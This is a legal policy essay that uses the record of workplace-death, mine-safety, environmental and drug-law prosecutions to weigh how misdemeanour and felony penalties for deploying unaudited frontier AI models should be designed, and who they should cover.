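According to the manual, an employer acts wilfully if it intentionally disregards a standard or is plainly indifferent to it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the employer meant to hurt anyone, and the employer can't defend itself by saying it thought its own method was safe. Under a similar rule for AI, a laboratory that knowingly skipped an audit because its engineers trusted the model would still be guilty.

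The offence applies only to employers, which has protected many managers. In *United States v. Doig*, three workers had died on a tunnel project, and their company had been convicted. Prosecutors charged the project's manager with aiding and abetting the company's crime, but Chief Judge Bauer (1991) held for the Seventh Circuit that Congress had not meant to make employees liable in this way. A director or officer can still count as an employer, but the Justice Department's clearest example is a man who ran his company as if he were its sole owner. At a large company, the managers who know most about a danger often cannot be prosecuted under this offence.

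Corporate structure can also protect a company from prosecution. In *United States v. MYR Group* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to let prosecutors use the offence against a parent company over the deaths of its subsidiary's workers. The court feared that a broader reading would turn the Act into a product liability law, making the seller of a defective espresso machine potentially liable if the machine scalded a waiter.

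These cases suggest that if an AI statute said only that "no developer shall deploy" an unaudited model, a court might decide that the developer was the company alone, or only the subsidiary that trained the model. The statute should therefore provide for a named officer and state when a parent company is liable.

### Fifty years of prosecutions

In the 32 years to 2003, OSHA referred 151 cases to the Justice Department. Prosecutors declined two-thirds of them, and only eight led to prison sentences for company officials, according to Frontline's *Criminal Prosecutions of Workplace Fatalities*. In three of the eight, the officials went to prison for offering bribes or lying to investigators. In the other five, six people served between 45 days and six months for the safety crime itself. One of the six was Robert Swing, whose tank-cleaning company in Georgia had not bought rescue equipment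 despite a warning from OSHA. A worker entered a tank alone and died from the fumes.

All six owned the business, as one would expect under a law that punishes "employers". An owner who runs a plumbing or demolition firm can hardly argue that someone else was the employer.

Later totals are higher but still small. David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, told a House committee in 2009 that there had been 71 prosecutions and 42 months of jail time since 1970 (*Keeping America's Promise of a Safe Work Place*). By about 2014, according to the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, the totals had reached 88 prosecutions and 100 months, against more than 390,000 workplace deaths (Safety and OSHA News, *Record number of criminal prosecutions for worker deaths*). The National Law Review's *OSH Law Primer, Part XIII* (2025) gives 115 prosecutions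 by 2022.

Recent activity looks lower still. TRAC's *Civil and criminal penalties*, a page from a Syracuse University project that tracks federal enforcement, showed two prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year by August. That count covers all the crimes in section 666, including false records. According to Common Dreams, the AFL-CIO's 2026 report says the Trump administration had made no criminal referrals under the Act. Both figures can be right, because cases take years. In February 2026, for instance, a Massachusetts concrete company pleaded guilty over a death three years earlier (Providence Business News' *Freetown company pleads guilty to OSHA violations after worker's death*).

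OSHA carried out 909 inspections after deaths or catastrophes in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly more than the year before. But the agency is finding fewer wilful violations, which are required to prosecute anyone for a death. In *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026) report a letter in which six Democratic senators cite a 42% fall in such findings between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The president's 2025 order discouraging the prosecution of regulatory crimes also applies here, and the Department of Labor's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) explains how the department plans to follow it.

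### Why are there so few cases?

Prosecutions are more fairly compared with the deaths that OSHA blamed on wilful violations than with all workplace deaths, because most workplace deaths involve no crime and including them exaggerates the failure. Between 1982 and 2002 there were 1,242 cases involving wilful violations, in which 2,197 workers died. OSHA referred 119 of these cases (about 10%) to the Justice Department, which pursued 51 (about 4% of the total), according to EHS Today's *Justice Dept. Drops Most Criminal OSHA Referrals*. EHS Today's *NY Times Articles Show Lack of Criminal Prosecutions for Worst OSHA Regulations Violators* repeats *New York Times* figures that put the referral rate lower, at 7%.

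The narrow definition of the crime cannot explain most of this gap, because in all 1,242 cases a worker had died and OSHA had found the violation wilful. Some cases would have been too weak for a criminal court, where the standard of proof is higher, but more than nine in ten never reached a prosecutor.

Part of the reason is the procedure for referring a case. The National Law Review explains that an OSHA area director must first persuade a regional director, and then a Labor Department lawyer must agree that the case is strong enough. Head office decides on sensitive cases. The Justice Department considers whether a case is worth prosecuting only after these steps. OSHA's inspectors are also not trained as criminal investigators, as Uhlmann pointed out, so somebody else has to interview witnesses again and obtain search warrants.

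The low penalty probably discourages officials at every stage. Uhlmann testified that most federal prosecutors' offices concentrate on felonies and rarely begin a complex case if a misdemeanour is the most serious charge available. He gave the example of Atlantic States, a New Jersey pipe foundry owned by McWane, where managers had concealed a worker's death and several injuries. Prosecutors from his section brought a 35-count indictment but left out the workplace-death offence, because a misdemeanour would have lengthened a seven-month trial and distracted the jury from the felonies. An inspector who knows this has little reason to spend months preparing a referral.

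Uhlmann was arguing for tougher penalties, and his evidence does not isolate the effect of the cap. His best comparison is with environmental law, where most crimes are felonies. In the 2014 fiscal year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened 271 criminal cases, and defendants received 155 years of jail time, according to Safety and OSHA News. But the EPA has its own criminal investigators, and most environmental crimes don't require a death. Either difference could explain much of the gap in prosecutions.

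Prosecutors can also use the misdemeanour when they choose to. In August 2022 the Justice Department announced two cases based on the workplace-death offence alone. One was against Tampa Electric, which had failed to brief workers about the hazards of a job. A judge fined the company $500,000 and put it on probation for three years (EHS Today's *OSHA Steps Up Prosecution of Safety Violations* (2022)). The environment division brought both cases, which suggests that a specialist unit with an interest in the subject can partly make up for a low maximum penalty.

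The offence's narrow definition excludes some serious violations altogether. In 1996 Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser plant in Idaho, ordered workers to clean sludge containing cyanide out of a storage tank. He refused to test it or to prepare the safety permit that OSHA's rules required. Scott Dominguez, who was 20, went in wearing jeans and a T-shirt and suffered permanent brain damage. OSHA found wilful violations, but Elias had not committed the workplace-death offence, because it requires a death and doctors had saved Dominguez's life.

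A crime of deploying a model without an audit avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone is hurt.

### Other ways to prosecute

Uhlmann was one of the lead prosecutors in the Elias case, and his team turned to environmental law. Handling hazardous waste in a way that knowingly puts someone in imminent danger is a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The jury convicted Elias of that and other crimes, including giving OSHA a permit that he had written and backdated after the accident. He was sentenced to 17 years in prison, including five for the false permit. Those five years were ten times the six-month maximum for the workplace-death offence.

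In 2005, the Justice Department made this approach a policy and began looking for environmental crimes that also endangered workers. At Atlantic States, four managers received sentences of between six months and more than five years, and the company was fined $8 million. After a worker was crushed to death at another McWane plant, in Texas, the company pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour in 2002 and paid $250,000. Uhlmann believes McWane took safety seriously only after the felony prosecutions, and employees told Frontline about a "new McWane". The company was also getting terrible publicity at the time, so the felony charges may not fully explain the change.

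Environmental law helps only when pollution or dangerous waste is involved, so it usually doesn't apply to a builder who sends workers into an unsupported trench. In 2007 just 9% of workplace deaths involved exposure to harmful substances or environments. Charges for false records are more widely available. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Criminal Convictions After OSHA Inspection* describes an employee who got 24 months in such a case, four times the maximum for a first workplace-death offence.

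Prosecutors would have fewer alternatives in an AI case than in a workplace-death case, because no equivalent of environmental law covers a model that endangers people without breaking into computer systems. A developer that lied to officials could be charged with making false statements, but that charge would not apply to one that openly released an unaudited model. The base offence would therefore have to be worth prosecuting on its own.

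States can also use their general manslaughter laws. After two workers drowned in a Boston trench in 2016, a Massachusetts judge convicted the company's owner, Kevin Otto, of manslaughter and sentenced him to two years. In New York, Harco Construction was convicted of manslaughter over a trench death in 2015, but the maximum fine was only $10,000. A felony conviction has little effect on a company when the fine is that low. New York has since raised the limit.

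California has gone furthest in changing the safety offence itself. Its law covers managers as well as employers, applies to permanent injuries as well as deaths, and allows up to three years in custody. A special bureau investigates workplace deaths and must send its findings to a prosecutor unless the evidence is legally insufficient. Barstow (2003) found in *When Workers Die*, a *New York Times* series, that California led the country in prosecuting employers over deaths at work. California's record suggests that reform can work, but the state changed several things at once, so we can't credit longer sentences alone. Few other states have raised their criminal penalties, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation.

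### A mining executive goes to prison

A different federal statute, the Mine Act of 1977, covers coal mines. Its maximum prison term for a first offence is only a year, but a mine operator who wilfully breaks a safety standard commits an offence even if nobody is hurt. Directors, officers and agents face the same penalties if they knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out the violation. The table compares the two laws with a 2009 bill to reform the workplace-death offence.

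| | Workplace-death offence | Mine Act | 2009 reform bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | An employee's death | None | Death or serious injury |
| Individuals covered | Those who count as the "employer" | Operators, and directors, officers and agents who knowingly took part | Employers, including responsible corporate officers |
| Maximum for a first offence | Six months | One year | Ten years if a worker dies |
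| Maximum for a repeat offence | One year | Five years | 20 years if a worker dies |

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Inspectors had cited the mine more than 500 times in the previous year. Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had received daily reports of violations. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of one year in prison and fined him $250,000.

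The workplace-death offence would have been much harder to use against him. A Massey subsidiary ran the mine, so his lawyers could have argued that neither he nor Massey was the miners' employer. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that particular violations caused the explosion, whereas under the Mine Act they had to prove only that he had conspired to break the rules.

Blankenship's case shows that a one-year maximum sentence doesn't stop prosecutors from pursuing the head of a large company. It is weak evidence that they would do so routinely, because it followed the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. Prosecutors also charged him with felonies for misleading investors and regulators about safety, but the jury acquitted him of those. Without the felony charges, they might have been less willing to spend years on the case.

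The chief executive's one-year sentence also looked light beside those of three less senior Massey employees, who received between 21 months and three and a half years for felonies such as lying to investigators and conspiring to obstruct inspectors. Many of the miners' families considered his sentence an insult.

Mining also has far more inspectors for each workplace. The law requires them to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and their citations helped show what Blankenship knew. OSHA and its state counterparts would need more than a century to inspect every workplace they cover, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI regulator could work more like the mine inspectors.

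### Congress has not raised the penalty

Members of Congress have been trying to strengthen the workplace-death offence for more than 20 years. By 2009 they had introduced the Protecting America's Workers Act in four successive Congresses, and it had never got out of committee. Congress has not passed the version described in the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Protecting America's Workers Act*, which would make it a felony to cause a death or serious injury by knowingly violating the rules, and would extend the penalties to officers and directors.

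The main environmental crimes also began as misdemeanours, but Uhlmann testified that Congress made them felonies within about a decade because it recognised that prosecutors generally save their resources for felonies. A weak offence can therefore be a first step, but the workplace offence shows that it can also stay weak for half a century. Supporters of an AI misdemeanour should not accept a poor design in the hope of improving it later.

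### How much applies to an AI offence?

The workplace-death offence requires proof that the employer acted wilfully, so its record cannot show what would happen if prosecutors did not have to prove fault. Strict liability could make a low maximum penalty less of a problem. A prosecutor who would not spend a year proving wilfulness to get a six-month sentence might spend a few weeks proving that a company launched a model without an evaluator's report.

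An AI offence would also have fewer potential defendants, and they would be easier to watch. A trench collapse at a small building firm may get no attention outside the local news, but millions of people notice when a large laboratory releases a model. Officials could not easily overlook an unaudited launch, though they could still decide not to act. Breaches during internal testing would be harder to spot.

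Everyone known to have gone to prison for the workplace-death offence by 2003 owned the business. Frontier laboratories are large companies with good lawyers and many layers of management, and the offence has worked worst against companies like these. Strict liability would not solve that problem if the statute did not make clear which executives were responsible.

A heavier penalty would not get a case to court. Congress could copy California by requiring the Commerce Department to refer every apparent breach to a specialist unit in the Justice Department, unless the evidence was plainly insufficient. The unit should publish the number of cases it declines, with brief reasons. An administration opposed to criminal penalties for regulatory breaches could still refuse to prosecute, but it would have to do so openly.

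## When should a violation become a felony?

One reason to give an AI offence a felony tier is that prosecutors lack interest in misdemeanours. Another is fairness, because a company that hides a failed safety test deserves a heavier penalty than one that launches a day before its audit report arrives. Legislatures have turned lesser crimes into felonies when the offender had an earlier conviction, had a guilty state of mind or caused serious harm. For frontier AI, a guilty state of mind is the best trigger, as long as the statute doesn't reward companies for staying ignorant.

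### The triggers in existing law

Under section 333(a)(2) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, shipping a misbranded or adulterated drug becomes a felony if the person does it after a conviction under the same section has become final, or "with the intent to defraud or mislead". The Clean Water Act, which controls what companies discharge into rivers and lakes, increases penalties mainly according to how culpable the offender's mental state was (section 1319 of Title 33). The table gives the maximum penalties for a first conviction under each tier, along with those in the law that protects migratory birds.

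| Law | What the prosecutor proves | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A violation | One year | $1,000 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A violation after a final conviction, or with intent to defraud or mislead | Three years | $10,000 |
| Clean Water Act | A negligent violation | One year | $25,000 a day |
| Clean Water Act | A knowing violation | Three years | $50,000 a day |
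| Clean Water Act | A knowing violation by someone who knows it puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years | $250,000, or $1 million for an organisation |
| Clean Water Act | Knowingly making a false statement or tampering with a monitor | Two years | $10,000 |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | A violation | Six months | $15,000 |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Knowingly selling a protected bird, or taking one in order to sell it | Two years | $2,000 |

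Under the Clean Water Act, an earlier conviction doubles every prison term, so even a second negligent violation is a felony. By contrast, a second offence involving a workplace death is still a misdemeanour.

Knowing endangerment, the 15-year crime, doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Other laws make the penalty depend on the result. Under section 242 of Title 18, an official who wilfully violates someone's civil rights faces up to one year in prison, up to ten if the victim suffers bodily injury, and up to life or a death sentence if the victim dies. But the prosecutor must prove wilfulness even for the one-year version.

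The earlier-conviction trigger is unusual because it can produce a felony without proof of a guilty mind. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Marschall* (2023), Richard Marschall was a naturopath in Washington state with a 2017 conviction for selling misbranded drugs. In March 2020 he advertised a garlic product and a tree starch on Facebook, claiming that together they could crush dozens of viral infections, and an undercover FDA agent bought a set. The jury found that the labelling was false or misleading and that the products were missing from a compulsory register of drugs. The FDA found nobody harmed by the products, but the judge sentenced Marschall to eight months in prison.

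Marschall argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the labelling was false or was reckless about it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because Congress had built this felony on a misdemeanour that needs no guilty mind, and had mentioned intent only in the alternative trigger. The court also thought that a previous conviction largely serves the purpose of a mental element, because it warns a person that he is in a heavily regulated business and must take care. The new violation doesn't have to involve the same drug. But the court called this an "unusual case", so drafters should not read it as general permission to create felonies without fault.

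### Migratory birds and the constitutional limit

In 1960, Congress made selling a protected bird a felony with a maximum sentence of two years. It wanted to punish commercial hunters more heavily than people who hunted for pleasure, but it did not require a mental element or an earlier conviction.

In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the Sixth Circuit held that Congress can create a crime without requiring a guilty mind only if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation. Robert Wulff had sold an undercover agent a necklace made of hawk and owl talons, which was a felony under the statute even if he did not act knowingly. The court held the felony provision unconstitutional because two years in prison was too severe a penalty and a felony conviction in Michigan also took away a person's right to sit on a jury or own a gun. The ruling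 did not affect the statute's misdemeanours.

The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Engler* (1986). Engler had sold protected birds and bird parts to undercover agents. The government conceded that the Constitution required a guilty mind and asked the court to read that requirement into the statute. The majority refused and upheld the felony as written. It thought the gap between maximum sentences of six months and two years was too small to decide a constitutional question, and it cited Supreme Court decisions upholding strict liability for crimes with maximums of five and ten years. In its view, the Constitution allows strict liability when a person would hardly be surprised to learn that the conduct was not innocent.

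Judge Higginbotham agreed that Engler's conviction should stand, but only because the trial judge had told the jury to decide whether Engler acted knowingly. Higginbotham worried that a felony label can damage a person's reputation and job prospects long after the sentence ends.

Congress added "knowingly" to this statute's felony provision in 1986, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918* (2017). It kept strict liability for most of the misdemeanours. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that courts generally still apply strict liability to direct acts such as shooting or trapping a bird, but disagree about accidental deaths at places such as wind farms. In 1998 Congress also relaxed the misdemeanour of hunting over ground baited with food, so hunters are now guilty only if they knew or reasonably should have known about the bait.

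The Supreme Court has never resolved the conflict between *Wulff* and *Engler*. Under *Engler*'s reasoning, a strict-liability AI felony might well survive, since a frontier developer would hardly be surprised that the law forbids releasing an unaudited model. But *Wulff* still binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and the first executive convicted of a felony without fault would appeal. Congress can avoid years of litigation by requiring knowledge for the felony. It would lose little, because the misdemeanour would still cover unknowing violations.

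### Four triggers for a frontier AI felony

Defying an order is the easiest felony trigger to defend. Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer on 1 June to withdraw an unaudited model within five days, and customers can still use it on 10 June. The prosecutor would need the order, proof that the company received it, and evidence that the model was still available. Under the Clean Water Act, an order must describe the violation with reasonable specificity and set a deadline, and officials must serve a copy on the appropriate corporate officers. An AI statute should copy these rules. An officer who has personally received the order can't plausibly claim ignorance of it.

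Making it a felony to disobey an official order encourages companies to obey an order before contesting it, so they need a quick hearing before a judge. Unlike the permit-refusal felony in the 2024 model bill, this gives a developer no reason to avoid applying for permission, because officials can send it an order whether or not it has applied. For open weights, the felony should cover a developer that keeps hosting the files, but not one that fails to recall copies it no longer controls.

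Hiding test results from an evaluator is just as serious but harder to prove. The prosecutor must show that the result existed, and that the defendant knew about it and withheld or altered it to mislead. Giving the evaluator a weaker version of the model than the one the company plans to sell would be the AI equivalent of tampering with a pollution monitor. Federal law already punishes false statements to the government, but it may not cover a lie told only to a private evaluator, so the AI statute should expressly cover lies to evaluators.

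Making it a felony to withhold test results encourages companies to hand them over. But companies might hand over so many that the evaluator has to search for one alarming result among thousands of harmless ones. The statute should therefore require a short list of every result above a stated danger level, and make it a felony to deliberately leave one out.

A repeat violation is the simplest to prove, because the prosecutor needs only the court record of the earlier conviction and evidence of the new offence. After one conviction, a company would have a strong reason to stop any launch that lacked a report. But it might be a long time before any company was convicted twice. TRAC showed only six convictions under section 333 in the 2026 fiscal year by August, and the food and drug industries have far more firms than frontier AI. A conviction also isn't final while an appeal is pending, so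 a developer could release several more unaudited models in the meantime and commit only misdemeanours.

Making a repeat violation a felony can also be harsh. A laboratory that releases a dozen versions a year might make two honest mistakes five years apart, and the second would be a felony. Congress could count only recent convictions and require proof of at least negligence to convict an individual officer of the felony. A company would need less protection, since it can't go to prison or lose the right to sit on a jury.

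Mass harm is the most obvious reason for a heavy sentence but the hardest trigger to apply. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a drug law imposing a longer sentence if "death results" ordinarily requires prosecutors to prove that the victim would have lived without the defendant's drug. Suppose a criminal uses an unaudited model to attack a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer could argue that the criminal would have managed the attack with a different model, or that an audit would have approved its own model anyway, although a carefully worded statute could make the second argument irrelevant.

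Making a violation a felony when it causes harm encourages companies to prevent disasters, but it also makes the sentence depend on luck and gives employees a reason to hide their model's part in an accident. If the prosecutor did not have to prove a guilty mind, the felony would also have the defect the court found in *Wulff*.

Knowing endangerment is a better model because it applies before anyone is hurt. It would cover an executive who has seen tests in which a model reliably helps people poison a water supply, knows that a customer is trying to do so, and leaves the model running. It would not cover an executive who sincerely believed the safeguards worked. An executive's public warning that AI might one day cause a catastrophe would not be enough, because a general fear is not knowledge of an imminent danger. Convictions would be rare, which is acceptable for a crime with a 15-year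 maximum sentence.

### Does a knowledge test reward ignorance?

If a company commits a felony only when it knows its model is dangerous, the company has a reason not to find out. Suppose an extra safety test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and that fixing it would delay the launch at a cost of $50 million. Skipping the test saves the company $11 million on average and protects it from a charge of knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

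If skipping the test were itself an offence with a $20 million fine, a company certain of being convicted would save money by running the test. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping conviction, the expected fine would be only $10 million, and skipping the test would be cheaper again. These figures leave out a company's ordinary reasons for testing, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits, but they show that a legal duty to test needs reliable enforcement as well as a large fine.

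The strict-liability misdemeanour partly removes the incentive to avoid testing, since a developer that skips a compulsory audit is guilty whatever it knew. Developers would still have an incentive to skip tests that the law does not require, which are especially valuable because researchers use them to look for dangers that nobody has yet listed. A knowledge-based felony could also discourage employees from writing down their worries.

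The Clean Water Act deals with this problem by having the EPA require polluters to install monitors, sample what they discharge and keep records. Neglecting these duties carries the same penalties as an illegal discharge, with up to one year in prison for negligence and three for a knowing breach, so a factory gains little by leaving its monitor switched off. Inspectors can also enter a site and take their own samples.

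The 2024 model bill contained a similar duty. As Mowshowitz describes it, developers of medium-concern systems would have had to test them every month during training. If a system scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have had to report the score and stop.

A duty to test works less well for AI than for water, because a developer can test a model half-heartedly and find nothing. The evaluator should therefore run some of the tests itself and be free to choose others at short notice.

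Wilful-blindness rules cover people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning of it. For knowing endangerment, the Clean Water Act lets prosecutors prove an individual's knowledge with evidence that he took "affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information". An executive who cancelled a test after seeing alarming early results would risk liability under either rule, but one who never thought to ask would not.

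A felony would also be hard to prove because the people who test a model are not the ones who approve its launch. In an endangerment case under the Clean Water Act, prosecutors cannot treat an individual as knowing what only his colleagues knew. The AI statute could fix this by requiring the named officer to read and sign a summary of the worst test results before each launch. Signing without reading the summary would be evidence of wilful blindness.

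Credit for prompt disclosure is most useful for voluntary tests. The Clean Water Act's rules on oil spills are a precedent. The person in charge of a ship or facility must report a spill immediately or face up to five years in prison. In return, prosecutors cannot use the report against an individual in a criminal case, except one for perjury or making a false statement.

An AI statute could protect a developer from a felony charge based on a dangerous test result if the developer reported the result within 72 hours and suspended the affected use. The developer would still be liable for any missing audit. Some developers would escape punishment they deserved, but without the protection they might never have run the test. The protection should end if the developer resumed sales before fixing the problem, and it should not cover a developer that reported only after learning of an investigation.

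The law should rely mainly on the duty to test, because that duty applies to careless companies as well as calculating ones. Wilful-blindness rules are a backstop for the worst cases, and disclosure credit reduces the risk a company takes by voluntarily looking for problems.

### Fallback verdicts and plea bargains

If the felony consists of the misdemeanour plus knowledge, lawyers call the misdemeanour a lesser included offence. Under the federal rules of criminal procedure, a jury that doubts the defendant's knowledge can acquit him of the felony and still convict him of the misdemeanour. In an AI case, there would seldom be much doubt that the company had launched the model without a report, so a prosecutor could charge a felony that is hard to prove without much risk of getting no conviction at all. In Blankenship's trial, the jury rejected the felonies but convicted him of a misdemeanour.

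A reliable fallback would make prosecutors more willing to prosecute large companies, which they have rarely done under the workplace-death offence. It could also tempt them to bring weak felony charges. The fallback would not be available for every felony. For example, a developer might mislead an evaluator months before deploying a model, so that felony does not necessarily include an unlawful deployment. If both offences occurred, prosecutors would have to charge them separately.

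Most federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so the misdemeanour might matter more in negotiations than at trial. An executive facing several years in prison for a felony could plead guilty to the misdemeanour instead, without admitting that he knew about the violation. The prosecutor would avoid a long dispute about what a large company's leaders knew. The executives in the OxyContin case pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour of this kind, as did the DeCosters.

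These bargains put pressure on innocent people to plead guilty. An executive who honestly believed that the audit was complete has a good defence to the felony but none to the misdemeanour. He may plead guilty to the misdemeanour even if the felony charge is weak, because a trial could only make things worse. The public may then never learn whether he knew the audit was incomplete. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring prosecutors to publish the evidence of knowledge when they drop a felony charge in exchange for a plea.

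A guilty plea would also count as an earlier conviction. If Congress copied section 333(a)(2) exactly, the next violation would be a felony without proof of knowledge, as it was for Marschall. A company that accepted a misdemeanour as an easy way to end a case would have to be much more careful afterwards. A company that foresaw this might refuse to plead guilty, and prosecutors would then have to prove even simple cases at trial.

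Frequent plea bargains could also weaken the case for strict liability, which depends partly on convictions doing little harm to a person's reputation. If executives who knew what they were doing regularly pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, people would assume that everyone convicted of it had known. An officer convicted over a report filed a day late would then face the same suspicion. Prosecutors should tell the court when they have no evidence that a defendant knew, as they did for the DeCosters.

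## Would a misdemeanour deter the leaders of AI firms?

A misdemeanour would probably make executives check that the audit report had arrived before they approved a launch. It would be much less likely to stop a founder who knew there was no report and expected to make tens of millions of dollars by launching anyway. The United States has never tried such a law on AI companies, and research on other industries is inconclusive.

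### The break-even chance of conviction

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, people break the law when they expect to gain more than they lose. The expected loss is the cost of a conviction multiplied by the chance of one. If a crime brings in $1 million and a conviction costs $4 million, the break-even chance is 25%, and anyone who thinks the risk is higher will obey. If the crime brings in more than a conviction costs, the break-even chance is above 100%, and even certain conviction would not deter it.

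An AI company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "very large" developers, takes in almost $14 million a day. Suppose it launches a model a month before the evaluator's report is due and makes an extra $40 million, about a tenth of its usual monthly revenue.

A hired officer and the founder could each have stopped the launch. If the model comes out early, the officer gets a $200,000 bonus and the founder's shares rise in value by $50 million. If a conviction would cost either of them $3 million in lost earnings and other expenses, each would pay $20 million to stay out of jail, and judges jail one convicted officer in four, then a conviction costs each of them $8 million on average.

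| Decision-maker | Gain from launching early | Cost of a conviction | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, ordinary maximum fine | $40 million | $200,000 | 20,000% |
| Company, $20 million fine | $40 million | $20 million | 200% |
| Company, fine of twice the gain | $40 million | $80 million | 50% |
| Company, $20 million fine and $180 million in lost business | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
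| Hired officer | $200,000 | $8 million | 2.5% |
| Founder | $50 million | $8 million | 625% |

The gains and personal costs are invented, but some of the results don't depend on them. If the fine is twice the gain, the company breaks even at a 50% chance of being fined, however large the gain. A fixed fine matters less as companies grow. $20 million is about a day and a half of revenue for this company, and about three and a half hours for one with ten times the revenue.

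The actual chance of conviction depends on whether officials notice the violation, whether prosecutors bring a case and whether they win it. Officials would notice a public launch, so if prosecutors charged one case in three and won nine in ten of those, the chance would be 30%. That would deter the hired officer, and also the company if it expected to lose $180 million of business, but not the founder. If officials discovered only one unlawful internal test in five, the chance would fall to 6%, which would deter only the hired officer.

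Prosecutors might be much less active than this. They pursued about 4% of the fatal cases in which OSHA found wilful violations, and Executive Order 14294 tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead of strict-liability prosecutions.

The model also assumes that executives weigh the risk of jail against the reward. Some would refuse to run any risk of jail, whatever the reward, and others would underestimate the risk because nobody they knew had gone to jail for a similar offence.

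### What can an employer pay for?

A company can often pay an officer's fines and legal costs, but he must serve any jail sentence himself. The rules on reimbursement come mainly from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Section 145 of the state's corporation law, *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance*, allows a company to reimburse an officer for legal expenses, judgments and fines, even in a criminal case. He must have acted in good faith, reasonably believed that he was not acting against the company's interests, and had no reasonable cause to believe that his conduct was unlawful. As HGV, a timeshare company, explains in a filing, a conviction does not by itself create a presumption that an officer failed this test.

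An officer convicted of knowingly releasing an unaudited model could hardly claim to have acted in good faith. A Delaware judge refused to let Harkonen, a former drug company chief executive found guilty of fraud, reargue his state of mind so that his company would cover his costs. But a conviction for the strict-liability misdemeanour would not settle what the officer knew, so if his staff had shown him a forged report, the company could lawfully pay his fine.

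The closest case is *Hermelin v. K-V Pharmaceutical* (2012), about a chief executive who had pleaded guilty to strict-liability drug misdemeanours. The Delaware judge did not treat the plea as proof of bad faith and wanted more evidence before deciding. Law Journal Newsletters (2012) welcomed the decision because there was little precedent.

The law firm Potter Anderson explains that a Delaware company must reimburse an officer who defends himself successfully, and may pay his lawyers during the case. Many large corporations go further than the law requires and promise their officers broad protection in advance. A $100,000 fine would therefore rarely cost an honest officer anything.

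Congress could bar AI companies from paying fines imposed on their officers, as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act does for fines under that Act. The statute could still let companies pay for their officers' lawyers, since an officer who can't afford a defence may plead guilty to something he didn't do.

Directors' and officers' insurance usually excludes criminal fines, so it helps mainly with legal bills. According to Jones Day's *The Conduct Exclusion In D&O Policies* (2012), a common clause excludes only "deliberate" criminal acts, and only after a final judgment. An officer convicted without proof of fault would probably stay covered under that wording. The officer might lose cover under a stricter clause quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Dishonest, Fraudulent, and Criminal Acts* (2016), which excludes any criminal act that was in fact committed.

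Courts disagree about when a judgment is final. The D&O Diary's *Court Holds Fraud Exclusion with Final Adjudication Language Precludes Coverage* (2022) reports that many courts outside New York have made insurers keep paying legal fees during an appeal. The National Law Review's *New York Court Holds Insurer Can Recoup Defense Costs* reports that a federal court in New York let an insurer recover its payments from a former chief executive convicted of bribery, even though his appeal was still pending. For an executive, the risk of having to repay several million dollars in legal fees is a greater threat than the fine.

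### What a misdemeanour cost three drug executives

The OxyContin case shows how far the consequences of a misdemeanour conviction can exceed the sentence. Employees of the Purdue Frederick Company had marketed the painkiller as less addictive and less open to abuse than its rivals, with intent to defraud or mislead. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony, and three senior executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to the strict-liability misdemeanour. They admitted having the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the false claims, but did not admit knowing about them.

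According to the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), each man received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. The judge also ordered them to give up a combined total of about $34.5 million in pay, an average of $11.5 million each, or 2,300 times the fine.

The health department originally excluded the men from federal health programmes for 20 years, which meant that those programmes would not pay for anything they supplied. It cut the period to 15 years because they had helped law enforcement fight OxyContin abuse, and then to 12 because it lacked substantial evidence that their crimes had harmed patients. The normal period for a misdemeanour was three years, and the longest that the department's appeals board had approved under the same provision was four.

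Judge Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that the department could exclude the men because the facts behind their convictions involved fraud, even though they had not committed fraud themselves. He saw no serious constitutional problem, since the government may refuse to deal with officers who failed to prevent a fraud against it. But he sent the case back for the department to explain properly why the exclusion should last 12 years. Judge Williams, who pointed out that the men had spent their working lives acquiring skills specific to the drug industry, would also have required the department to explain what kind of link to fraud was enough.

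Washington Legal Foundation's *Time for Supreme Court Review of Corporate “Status Crime” Legal Doctrine* (2012) described the result as effectively a lifetime exclusion. The foundation had supported the executives in court, but its description is fair for men near the end of their careers.

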